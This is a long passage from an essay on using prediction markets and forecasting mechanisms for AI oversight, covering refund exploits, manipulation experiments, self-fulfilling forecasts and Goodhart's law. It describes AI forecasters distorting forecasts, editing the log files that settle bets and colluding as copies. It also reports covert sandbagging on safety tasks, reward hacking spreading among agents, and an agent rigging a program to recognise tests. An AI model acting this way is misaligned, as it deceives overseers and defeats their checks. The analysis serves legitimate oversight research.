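Their solution is to sell the expert shares in the project. Each share might pay *W* dollars, with the overseer charging one cent for the first share, two cents for the second, and so on. An expert who expects *W* to be 0.62 under the best plan will buy 62 shares, which reveals his forecast. The shares cost him $19.53 in total and he expects them to pay $38.44, for a gain of $18.91. If he recommended a plan with an expected *W* of 0.58, he would buy 58 shares and expect to gain only $16.53, so he gains most by recommending the best plan.

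This creates problems for AI oversight. The overseer can't strictly reward an honest report of the chance of an outage as a separate number, although that may be what she most wants to know. The forecaster also does better when the measure goes up, which gives it the kind of goal that Bengio and colleagues designed their Scientist AI to avoid. With several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that none can be allowed to profit when the project goes badly, at least in the general case where any of them might hold decisive information. Futarchy, by contrast, lets anyone sell a policy's contracts and profit if it fails, and Hanson relies on such traders to expose bad proposals.

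*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. They then gain nothing from an option being easy to predict, because they would all predict it well. The overseer can choose the option with the highest average forecast, without randomizing, and still get honest forecasts for that option. To get strict honesty about every option, she could choose an option on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. But small errors would then create disagreements about every option, and her choice would be close to random. The method works best if the forecasters have the same information, as copies of one AI model might, though copies may also find it easy to cooperate.

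*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) considers an overseer who designs both the scoring rule and the rule for approving actions. The approval rule that serves her best destroys the forecaster's incentive to be honest, because a rule that makes good use of the forecasts also gives the forecaster a reason to distort them.

### The refund exploit

A falsely low forecast can also lead the government to reject a policy, so the forecast is never tested. Suppose a reform would bring welfare of 0.65, compared with 0.58 under the status quo. A rich opponent sells 10,000 of the reform's contracts at an average of $0.55 and drives the price down to $0.50. If the reform passed, each contract would pay $0.65 and he would lose about $1,000. But the government rejects the reform because of the low price, the exchange refunds every trade, and he can use the same money against the next reform.

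If a trader wrongly pushes down the price of contracts conditional on a reform, honest traders can buy them and push the price back up. But if they have less money than he does, the reform is still rejected and everyone's trades are refunded. The trader who was wrong loses nothing, so losses never drive him out of the market.

AI safety researchers saw the same fault in logical inductors, theoretical reasoning systems that set probabilities as if by trading among many small programs. When an agent built on a logical inductor must choose between $5 and $10, one program can bet that taking the $10 would bring nothing. The agent then takes the $5, so the bet never settles and the program keeps its money. A lone AI forecaster could do the same without having to outbid any rivals. If it reports that a plan would be a disaster, and the overseer believes it and rejects the plan, she will never find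 out whether the forecast was right.

One of several proposed remedies is to try a policy whenever enough people will bet on it at bold enough odds, even if the market price is against it. This works only if honest traders together have enough money to force a trial.

In another remedy, investors put money behind policies instead of forecasts. The government picks each policy with a probability equal to its share of the money, so a reform with $80,000 behind it and a rival with $20,000 would have chances of 80% and 20%. If the chosen policy falls short of the best possible result, its backers pay the backers of the others in proportion to the shortfall. Nobody can block a policy for free, because the only way to make it less likely is to risk money on an alternative. However, investors could lose money even if they knew exactly what each policy would do, and the government would sometimes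 choose the less popular policy. The original proposal suggests also using conditional markets to make the results less erratic, but not to pick the policy.

An exchange might also be able to settle a bet on a policy that nobody tried. A trader who predicts disaster would have to supply a model, written as a fairly short computer program, that fits the data so far. If opponents supplied a model that fit equally well but predicted no disaster, the exchange would make the first trader pay part of the loss. The proposal doesn't say who would judge the models or how, and judging them would be difficult because many different programs can fit the same data.

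Random trials would put the opponent's money at risk, but his expected loss would be small unless the payments are scaled up. If the government tries rejected reforms 5% of the time, he can expect to lose 5% of $1,000, or $50, which is a low price for blocking a reform. If the exchange multiplies gains and losses by 20 in those trials, his expected loss returns to $1,000, but he would also have to deposit enough to cover a loss of $20,000.

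A hospital manager could use the same idea on a small scale. If her forecaster says a plan will leave the wards without blood, she wouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to adopt it. But she could ask for a separate forecast of how the plan would affect bed linen stocks on one ward for a month, and toss a coin to decide whether to run that smaller trial.

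## Whether forecasters can bend the decision or the outcome

Suppose a supplier wants a hospital's linen contract, and the manager will use a market's forecasts to choose between suppliers. He could place trades that make the forecast favour his plan. He could also make his own bets pay off, for instance by betting that a rival will leave the wards short of linen and then delaying the rival's deliveries. Trading alone would make the price inaccurate, but if he also delays the deliveries, the price may be accurate because he has caused the shortage it predicted. An AI forecaster could try either method, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

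### Why a known manipulator may improve the price

A trade moves the price mainly because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. Hanson argues that a manipulator can move the price only by exploiting this suspicion. If traders recognise the manipulator and know why he is buying, they sell to him at the old price and expect to profit. If they can't tell which orders are his but know roughly how many he will place, they allow for that number. He can still move the price when they underestimate how eager he is to buy. At other times they will overestimate it, so Hanson expects manipulators to add noise to prices without biasing them on average.

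Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that the noise can even help. They adapt economist Albert Kyle's model of trading. In its simplest form, one trader knows what a contract is worth, others buy and sell at random, and a dealer who can't tell them apart sets the price from the total of their orders. Let *v* be the standard deviation of the contract's value, given what the public knows, and *n* the standard deviation of the random orders. Each contract that people buy raises the price by *v*/(2*n*), and the informed trader earns *vn*/2 on average.

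If *v* is $0.05 and *n* is 10,000 contracts, the informed trader earns $250 on average. Suppose a manipulator whose aims nobody can guess then raises *n* to 20,000. Each order moves the price half as much, the informed trader doubles the size of her orders, and the price stays exactly as accurate as before, but she now earns $500 on average. If studying the question costs $400, it is worthwhile only when the manipulator is trading, and his losses pay for it. This is why, in Hanson and Oprea's model, greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make prices more accurate. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* applies the idea to climate policy and welcomes rich manipulators with legislative agendas into markets on climate change.

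The argument holds only if other traders have enough money to absorb the manipulator's orders. Hanson points out that even Bill Gates, the richest person alive when Hanson wrote, had little compared with all speculators together. That may be true of a market on a national law, but a market on hospital linen might attract only a few traders. Hanson again answers that a market with power over something valuable will attract more speculators.

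The traders betting against a manipulator also need to know that somebody has a motive to push the price, and some of them need information that the manipulator can't fake. Finally, the bets have to settle. If the manipulator gets a policy rejected, he gets his money back, as the refund exploit showed, and the traders who bet against him earn nothing for their research.

### Laboratory markets

The early experiments supported Hanson's theory. In an experiment that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006, traders exchanged an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount that it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they knew what it would pay. The researchers then promised some traders extra money if the median price was high. The other traders allowed for this, and the attempts to raise the price had no lasting success. But the other traders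 knew which direction the manipulation would take, which is the easiest case for the theory.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who could watch the trading but not take part. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader saw a clue that was right two times in three. Observers earned money for guessing the value correctly, and manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target unrelated to the truth. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the researchers found no evidence that this made the observers' guesses less accurate.

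Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, thought these manipulators were too weak because they still bore their own trading losses. So they gave one manipulator a third of all the money in the market, told him the true value, and paid him only for misleading the observers. He could earn up to $12.50 in a three-minute trading period. Without a manipulator, the correlation between the average price and the price implied by all the traders' clues was 0.69 in one market and 0.59 in another. With manipulators it was 0.02, so prices were useless. The experiment had only one session of each kind and deliberately favoured the manipulators. It shows that a manipulator with enough money and motive can ruin a market, but it is weak evidence of how often that would happen. Unaccepted offers remained informative, so an overseer could learn more from the whole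 list of offers than from the prices of completed trades.

Manipulation can do damage even when prices remain informative. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, four managers watched eight traders and then voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the group chose the right one of three policies, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and earned 100 if it kept the status quo. Without manipulators, the highest price pointed to the right policy in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, this fell to 75% when everyone knew they were present, and to 68% when people knew only that there was a 50% chance of their being present.

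Following the highest price every time would still have earned about 200 points on average in the first of those cases and 144 in the second, but the managers didn't trust prices enough to do it. When manipulators were present, the managers averaged less than the 100 points they could have earned by ignoring the market. When manipulators were absent but the managers suspected them, they gave up 37% of what the right policy could have earned. These results support futarchy's binding rule, at least where manipulators are about as strong as these were. If the manipulators had been as strong as in Deck's experiment, the managers would have been right to ignore the prices.

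### Markets outside the laboratory

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The odds moved visibly. A few people seem to have followed these bets, but others bet the opposite way, and the net effect was close to zero. The effects of attempts to move election markets have also faded quickly. According to *When Predictions Become News*, an unknown trader once pushed a candidate's price from about 41 cents to nearly 49, which suggested an almost tied race, but the price soon fell back. Before Berlin's state election in 1999, a party's local headquarters emailed its members urging them to bet, because a large newspaper printed the market's prices every day.

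With single cases like these, nobody can know what the price would have done anyway. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved that problem by experimenting on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money that they could turn into donations to charity. They chose at random whether to push each price up five percentage points, push it down five points or leave it alone. The gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down shrank slowly:

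| Time since the trades | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

A futarchy bases its decision on the gap between a reform's price and the status quo's price. Judging by these markets, if somebody pushed the reform's price up five points and the status quo's price down five, about seven of the ten points added to the gap would remain after Hanson's two-week test.

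The markets Rasooly and Rozzi tested may be a poor guide to futarchy. They had 27 traders on average, and the researchers skipped any that would have cost more than $2 worth of play money to move. Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33% of the price change the researchers had caused within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, perhaps because traders had another estimate to check against, although that difference could be due to chance.

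The effect persisted with real money. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, this time with four-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. A gap remained on each of the six days they could track in full.

The contrast with Camerer's racetracks has several likely causes. A race is over within minutes, and regular bettors probably agree on roughly what a horse's odds should be. Few people have a firm view on whether some treaty will pass by June, so a new price can change their minds. Hanson's theory concerns manipulators whom other traders suspect, but nobody had much reason to suspect these trades, since a push of five points looks like an ordinary change of opinion. Large markets may not be safe either. Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a push of the same size could last longer there, because it costs more to undo and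 looks more like the work of an informed trader.

None of these experiments used conditional markets, where a trader can escape losses by changing the decision. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested such markets with two urns, each holding either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. The organiser wanted a black ball, drew from the urn with the higher price, and cancelled the market on the other urn. Traders knew what was in both urns and had no stake in the choice beyond their trading profits. Some manipulation occurred when a trader was alone with an automated dealer, but it disappeared when a second trader was present, because neither trader could be sure of making the last trade.

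That is encouraging for markets, but an overseer who relies on a single AI forecaster recreates the condition in which people did manipulate. Teschner and colleagues' participants had about fifteen minutes to discover how to do it, and an AI system trained on millions of such decisions would have far longer.

### The case for a gatekeeper

A DAO, or blockchain-run organisation, can use the price of its own token as its welfare measure and approve the proposals that traders clearly expect to raise it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that this invites abuse by people who request payment from the organisation's funds. The proposer collects the whole payment, while all token holders share the loss. If he stands to gain $1 million, he can lose $400,000 propping up the token's price in the market that assumes approval and still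 make $600,000.

Hanson would expect other traders to sell to the manipulator until the price fell, but the post gives reasons why they might not. Many holders would want a large premium before selling their tokens, and a mildly harmful proposal doesn't give them one. If the proposal is vague, sceptics can't tell whether the missing details are good or bad, so betting against it is risky. This is the exception Hanson allows, in which other traders think the manipulator may know something. A supplier can also threaten to withdraw if the organisation rejects him. This lowers the price conditional on rejection, and the market then correctly shows that paying him is better than refusing.

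The post's remedy is for reviewers to reject vague proposals, unenforceable promises and threats before trading starts. But the reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block proposals from their rivals, so the organisation has to trust them. The author knows of no other defence that covers every case.

A reader replied that the proposal would fail because traders would see approval of one such payment as a sign of more to come and mark the token down by several times the amount lost. The author answered that the market judges each proposal by the same rule, so approving one needn't make the next more likely to pass. If approval only reveals that the organisation was already easy to exploit, the lower price is another case of decision selection bias. The lower price might still protect the organisation, but it would do so by overstating the harm the payment caused.

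If AI agents can both submit plans and bet on them, someone has to check each plan for vague promises and hidden conditions before trading begins. This gatekeeping is a familiar part of AI oversight, and it is much of the reviewing that the hospital manager had hoped to hand over.

### Betting on an event and then causing it

An ordinary contract on an unlikely event offers a higher return for causing the event than for preventing it. Suppose the contract trades at *p* dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. Someone who can cause the event can buy the contract and earn a return of (1 − *p*)/*p*, while someone who can prevent it can bet against it and earn only *p*/(1 − *p*). At a price of 10 cents, those returns are 900% and 11%.

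One proposed remedy changes how much each side must deposit. The stakes for a software outage priced at 10 cents would be these:

| | Bets on an outage | Bets against an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if right, under either scheme | 90¢ | 10¢ |
| Usual deposit | 10¢ | 90¢ |
| Return on the usual deposit | 900% | 11% |
| Changed deposit | 90¢ | 10¢ |
| Return on the changed deposit | 100% | 100% |

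The person betting on an outage gets 80 cents back if there isn't one, so she still loses only 10 cents. If there is an outage, the person on the other side owes a further 80 cents. The returns are now equal, but a saboteur still makes 90 cents on every contract. The only saboteurs this change hinders are those short of money, and a lender could safely lend one the 80 cents, because she gets it back if there is no outage and has $1.80 if there is. The change also hinders an honest engineer who expects an outage and now needs nine times as much money to bet on it.

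Another approach is to pay forecasters more when things go well. Suppose a company pays its forecaster $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If he has put the chance of an outage at 90%, he earns 99 cents if it happens and 19 cents if it doesn't, so he has a reason to cause one. If the company adds a $1 bonus whenever there is no outage, he earns $1.19 without an outage, and he never earns more from an outage, whatever he forecast. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, he still maximizes his expected pay by forecasting honestly.

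The bonuses become expensive when there are many forecasters, because each one who could cause an outage needs a separate bonus. Shi, Conitzer and Guo proved in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009) that the cost of such schemes can grow in proportion to the number of participants. A company with 1,000 AI forecasters that can all reach its servers would owe up to $1,000 in bonuses for every day without an outage. The bonus also wouldn't help if a forecaster could place a larger bet somewhere else.

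Hanson replies that sabotage for profit is rare, even though anyone can already bet against a company's shares and then damage its factory. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who in 2002 set off a destructive program on about 1,000 of its computers after betting $20,000 that its shares would fall. He caused $3 million in damage, but the share price didn't fall and the police soon caught him. Few people can harm a whole company, fewer can harm a nation, and criminals who can do harm seem to prefer extortion. To swing a futarchy's decision, a saboteur would also have to commit to doing harm if the decision went one way but not the other. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but the supplier who threatens to walk away makes that kind of commitment, perhaps without breaking any law.

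### What bettors did in 2026

The large prediction markets of 2026 gave people many narrower things to tamper with. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) retells the account of Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel who reported on 10 March that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on the dates of Iranian strikes. Under the contract's terms, an intercepted missile didn't count, so his short report could cost some of them their winnings.

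The bettors wrote to Fabian asking for a correction, circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree to one, and offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. One man said that Fabian was about to cost his group $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Fabian didn't change the report. Nobody tried to affect the missile itself, because it was far easier to pressure the journalist who reported where it had landed.

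*Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings among the year's scandals. A contract on a city's temperature may settle on the reading from a single thermometer, which a bettor could tamper with. The research firm Four Pillars also counts weather readings among the outcomes that traders may be able to influence, and it advises caution about contracts that settle within minutes. *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026) describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say. He traded on inside knowledge, but someone who controls the script could also add a word to it to win a bet.

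Servan-Schreiber, who has run prediction markets for 25 years, would take most of the money out of them to remove most of the temptation to tamper with outcomes. In 2003 he compared his play-money market with a real-money rival on more than 200 American football games. Ranked among 1,947 individual forecasters, the play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. Small prizes would give forecasters no reason to threaten a reporter. They would do less to deter someone with a stake in the decision itself, who would tamper with the result even if the market paid nothing.

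These incidents do little to weaken Hanson's case for national welfare, because that measure averages many statistics over decades, with several agencies collecting the data, and doesn't depend on any single instrument. His case is much weaker for AI oversight, where the measures are narrow and settle quickly. The record of an outage, a test score or the number of sheets on a ward may depend on one log file, and the AI agent whose work it measures may be able to write to that file.

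### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster can also change the outcome just by announcing a forecast. Suppose nurses hoard gloves when they hear that gloves may run out. If the forecaster announces a chance *p* of a shortage, the true chance becomes

*f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

An accurate forecast has to satisfy *p* = *f*(*p*), and the only one that does is 50%. The Brier score, where lower is better, punishes it:

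| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast earns the worst score because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. The forecaster scores equally well by reassuring the nurses or alarming them, even though one announcement makes a shortage nine times as likely as the other. The damage is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. With *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.2*p*, the accurate forecast is 37.5%, but announcing about 33% earns the best score.

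In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. They showed that the forecasts with the best expected scores are generally inaccurate, and in their simulations the errors were often larger than 5 to 10%. For a yes-or-no question, an overseer can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as she likes, provided the forecast has only limited influence. They proved that no scoring rule can guarantee this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

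Even accurate forecasts wouldn't be enough. If nurses started hoarding supplies once the forecast chance of a shortage got high enough, forecasts of 5% and 95% might both prove accurate, because only the higher one would trigger hoarding. A forecaster who chose between them would then be deciding whether the ward runs short, even with a perfect record.

One solution is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, as Bengio and colleagues suggest for their Scientist AI. The manager could test these forecasts only by sometimes keeping them secret. *Joint Scoring Rules* offers another solution, which is to make forecasters compete so that none gains on its rivals by steering the overseer towards a more predictable world. This works if forecasts affect the world only through the overseer's choice, but it wouldn't work on the ward, where the nurses read the forecasts too.

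### Whether a thousand copies are a thousand traders

Hanson's defence against manipulation relies on traders who see different things. A thousand copies of one model may see nearly the same thing. If each forecast has the same error variance and any two errors have correlation *r*, averaging *N* forecasts is as good as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, a thousand copies are worth about 1.25 independent forecasters. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about ten.

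Models from different companies are more independent than copies of the same model, but perhaps not as independent as one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

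Correlated traders make manipulation easier. The supplier doesn't have to outspend a thousand copies if he can plant one misleading delivery report that all of them will read. Their trades will then move the price for him, and it will look as though a thousand traders agree. Losses won't correct the mistake either, because the copies all lose together and no better-informed trader profits at their expense unless the market also admits outsiders.

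Copies might also cooperate on purpose. If they are scored against one another, they can't raise their combined score by telling the same lie about the forecast, but they could still share an interest in the decision. They would hardly need to communicate, since each could predict the others by considering what it would do itself. An overseer can't assume that a model has no such interest. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matching tasks presented as capabilities research, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work.

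AI agents can pick up cheating from one another. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

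Unlike Vaid's agents, which were teammates, traders are rivals and can profit by betting against a cheat or exposing it. But traders also watch one another closely. If one AI trader won by editing the log file that settles the contracts, the others could see its profits and might earn more by copying it than by reporting it.

The hospital manager could bar the agent that runs the supply system from trading on its own results. That rule would achieve little if the traders were copies of the same agent, because the agent could still help their bets win. She would be safer buying forecasts from another developer's models, letting the ward staff trade as well, and having someone count the sheets by hand.

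## Whether the measure of success survives being optimised

Counting the sheets by hand would stop an AI agent from faking the hospital's records, but it wouldn't stop the manager from choosing a bad plan. Suppose one supplier offers good sheets, which would raise the ward's stock score by two points. Another offers a larger number of thin sheets that tear within a month. These would raise the score by three points, because it measures only the number of sheets, not their condition. Forecasters paid to predict the score should predict three points for the thin sheets, and they will be right. If the manager follows their forecasts, she will buy the worse sheets.

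The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, Kaufman's childcare swap raises GDP without producing anything extra. The harm from such errors in a measure depends on their size, how often extreme ones occur and how many options people compare.

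### What the best of 1,000 policies is really worth

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

measured value = true value + error.

In a hypothetical example, a country compares 1,000 policies whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The agencies that measure these values make errors, which follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. The forecasters know exactly what the agencies will report for each policy.

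Measured values then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The policy with the highest measured value therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the policy's true value is about 2.3.

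*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows how slowly the highest draw rises as the number of draws grows. The same arithmetic for shorter and longer lists of policies gives these averages:

| Policies compared | Score of the best-looking policy | Its true value | True value of the best policy on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

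In this well-behaved case, considering more policies still helps. The country gets about 71% of what it could have had by comparing the policies' true values, however many it considers.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a similar effect in business decisions. If a company picks the project with the highest estimated value, it should expect the project to fall short of the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The company can at least see the shortfall when the results come in. Under futarchy, the agencies would report 4.6, as the forecasters predicted, and the exchange would pay the traders in full, so the settlement would not reveal that half of the gain was an error in the measure.

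Futarchy also adopts many policies that aren't the highest-scoring option, because a proposal only has to clearly beat the status quo. Under the same assumptions, policies with lower scores are more likely to do real harm. The chance is 24% for a policy with a measured gain of 1 and 8% for one with a measured gain of 2.

### Larger errors and heavier tails

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for how much of a very high score is real when true values and errors both follow bell curves:

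real share = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

Here *a* is the variance of the true values (the square of their standard deviation) and *b* is the variance of the errors. The covariance between the true values and the errors, *c*, is positive if good policies tend to have errors that overstate their value, negative if bad policies do, and zero if the two are unrelated.

If errors have twice the standard deviation of true values, *b* is 4 and the real share falls from a half to a fifth. The highest-scoring of 1,000 policies then scores 7.25, but its true value is 1.45. The country therefore reports a higher score than it would with the better measure, but gets a smaller benefit.

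It can even end up worse off if the policies that flatter the measure tend to be the harmful ones. Keep *a* at 1 and *b* at 4, and let *c* be −1.5. The real share is now −0.5/2, or −0.25, so the best-looking policy scores about 4.6 and does about 1.1 units of harm. (Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their result only for cases where *a* is larger than *b*, but the ratio is also the slope of an ordinary regression line, which applies here too.)

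Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often than bell curves do. Suppose one policy in 1,000 contains an accounting trick that adds 20 to its score. A country that compares ten policies has a 1% chance of including one with the trick, while a country that compares 1,000 has a 63% chance. A policy with the trick will almost certainly get the highest score, since ordinary policies rarely score above 6. If only one policy on the list has the trick, that policy is on average no better than one picked at random.

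Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this, assuming that true value and error are independent. If the error has a much heavier tail than true value, then as people demand higher scores, the average true value of the options that pass eventually falls back to what it would have been with no selection. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, that average keeps rising instead.

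El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that with some heavy-tailed errors, the better options among the highest-scoring ones tend to have lower scores. They suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, which few social statistics could match, selecting fewer than the top 14% could be counterproductive. Lowering that threshold to 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

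El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The only fault in its measure of satisfaction was that it underestimated how far past recommendations would change what the user asked for. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of only 986. They describe this result as suggestive, since the model of the user is very simple.

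True quality can also rise and then fall as selection on a flawed measure increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an artificial case in which a model can give only a few different answers, and the highest-scoring of *n* sampled answers is chosen using a flawed measure. Average true quality is 0.31 with no selection and climbs to about 0.68 as *n* grows. It then falls towards 0.10 because a large enough sample nearly always includes a rare, bad answer that the measure overrates.

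Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training, and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about the errors in those two models, but a welfare measure may be less safe, because people with something to gain would deliberately look for its largest errors.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes this argument furthest. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe, defined as doing much worse than an agent that knows nothing. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because serious damage takes skill. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and also produces good results.

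The result depends on strong conditions. Nearly all the outcomes that a powerful optimiser might aim for must be far worse than the present, and people must be unable to supply enough information about their values to rule those outcomes out. The measure must also stay fixed, whereas voters in a futarchy could correct it later. Still, the result suggests that an overseer with an imperfect measure may do better with a limited search than an exhaustive one.

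Hanson's fee for submitting proposals would somewhat limit the search for high-scoring policies, but it would restrain an AI system less if the system could examine a million policies privately and pay to submit only the one with the highest expected score.

### Hanson's safeguards

Hanson accepts that speculators would approve a policy that raises the measure's error as readily as one that raises real welfare. He replies that businesses face the same problem when they set incentives for managers and sales staff, and often keep it under control. He adds that any government that learns from crude statistics runs a similar risk. That is true, but a minister who glances at GDP before deciding is much less likely to choose policies that exploit its flaws than a market that approves whatever raises GDP.

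His main remedy is to include everything important in the measure, even things that are hard to measure. To account for the beauty and comfort of city centres, for example, he would have many independent commissions rank centres around the world and use the median ranking. If nine panels judged each of the 1,000 policies, with errors as large as before but independent of one another, averaging their scores would raise the true value of the winning policy from 2.3 to about 3.1. If half of the error variance came from a mistake that all the panels shared, the true value would rise only to 2.6. A median is slightly less precise than an average when the errors follow a bell curve, but one corrupt panel can't move it far.

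More panels would not help if a policy exploited something they all overlooked. If every panel judged cities from photographs of the main square, a city could repaint the square and neglect the streets behind it.

For AI, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) recommends something closer to the opposite of Hanson's broad measure in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*. He would confine models to clearly defined fields, such as legal work, and judge them by simpler measures that are harder to game. Each term Hanson adds to a measure fills a gap but also gives optimisers something new to exploit. For a small job such as buying linen, a manager can probably list most of what matters and check it directly. A nation has too many concerns for a short list, so Hanson's approach makes more sense there.

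A policy can also raise the score by changing how people measure welfare. The linen supplier might propose that the hospital replace its hand counts with his own delivery records. The score would rise even if the ward received no extra sheets, and traders should forecast the rise. To prevent this, Hanson would ban such policies and have independent agencies measure welfare. He points out that a company that rewards its sales staff for customer satisfaction should not let them run the survey.

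Some policies change both people's welfare and how it is measured. Hanson's example is a treaty in which two countries agree, among other things, to count each other's welfare in their own measures. He would split it, so that elected representatives vote on the change to the measure and markets judge everything else. Other policies would be harder to divide. Closing rural clinics affects people's health, but it also removes places where doctors record illness, so the official figures might improve as health gets worse. A court would have to decide whether the effect on the records was large enough to block the policy.

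Legislators could misuse the measure too, by writing a favourite policy into it. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms, a power he compares to the rule that tax laws must not single out one person too directly. He would also rely on the public to treat such terms as a scandal. If both safeguards failed, he says, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy, with politicians choosing policies directly. Similarly, a hospital manager who adds ten points to the score of any plan that uses her preferred supplier has made the decision herself, whatever the forecasters predict.

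### Teachers, traders and agents

Teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the tests don't cover. Hanson cites the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom, who argued in 1991 that a flat salary can be better when other important results are hard to measure. He argues that futarchy need not neglect hard-to-measure values in the same way, because teachers dislike risk and make efforts that their employers can't see, while speculators are nearly indifferent to risk and exert no relevant hidden effort when they make an estimate. He concludes that a welfare measure can include even very noisy statistics.

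He is right about risk. If a school based part of a teacher's pay on an inspector's impression of how curious her pupils were, and luck could move her pay by $10,000 in either direction, she would want a higher salary to accept that risk. Luck in any one bet would hardly affect a trader with 1,000 small bets, so a country can include curiosity in its welfare measure more cheaply than a school can include it in a contract.

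Hidden effort is harder to dismiss, because people have to carry out the policies that traders approve. If the welfare measure includes test scores but not curiosity, traders may approve a law that pays every teacher by test scores. Teachers will then neglect curiosity, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect. Traders may foresee this, but they will count it as a loss, and perhaps reject the law, only if the measure includes curiosity. Hanson's answer therefore works only to the extent that the measure covers what people value.

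An AI system that both forecasts and acts is in much the same position as the teacher. It need not dislike risk, so noisy measures may be no problem, but it still chooses where to put its effort. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program and predict whether it will pass a set of tests. A genuine repair passes 90% of the time. The agent could instead make the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers, so that it passes every time.

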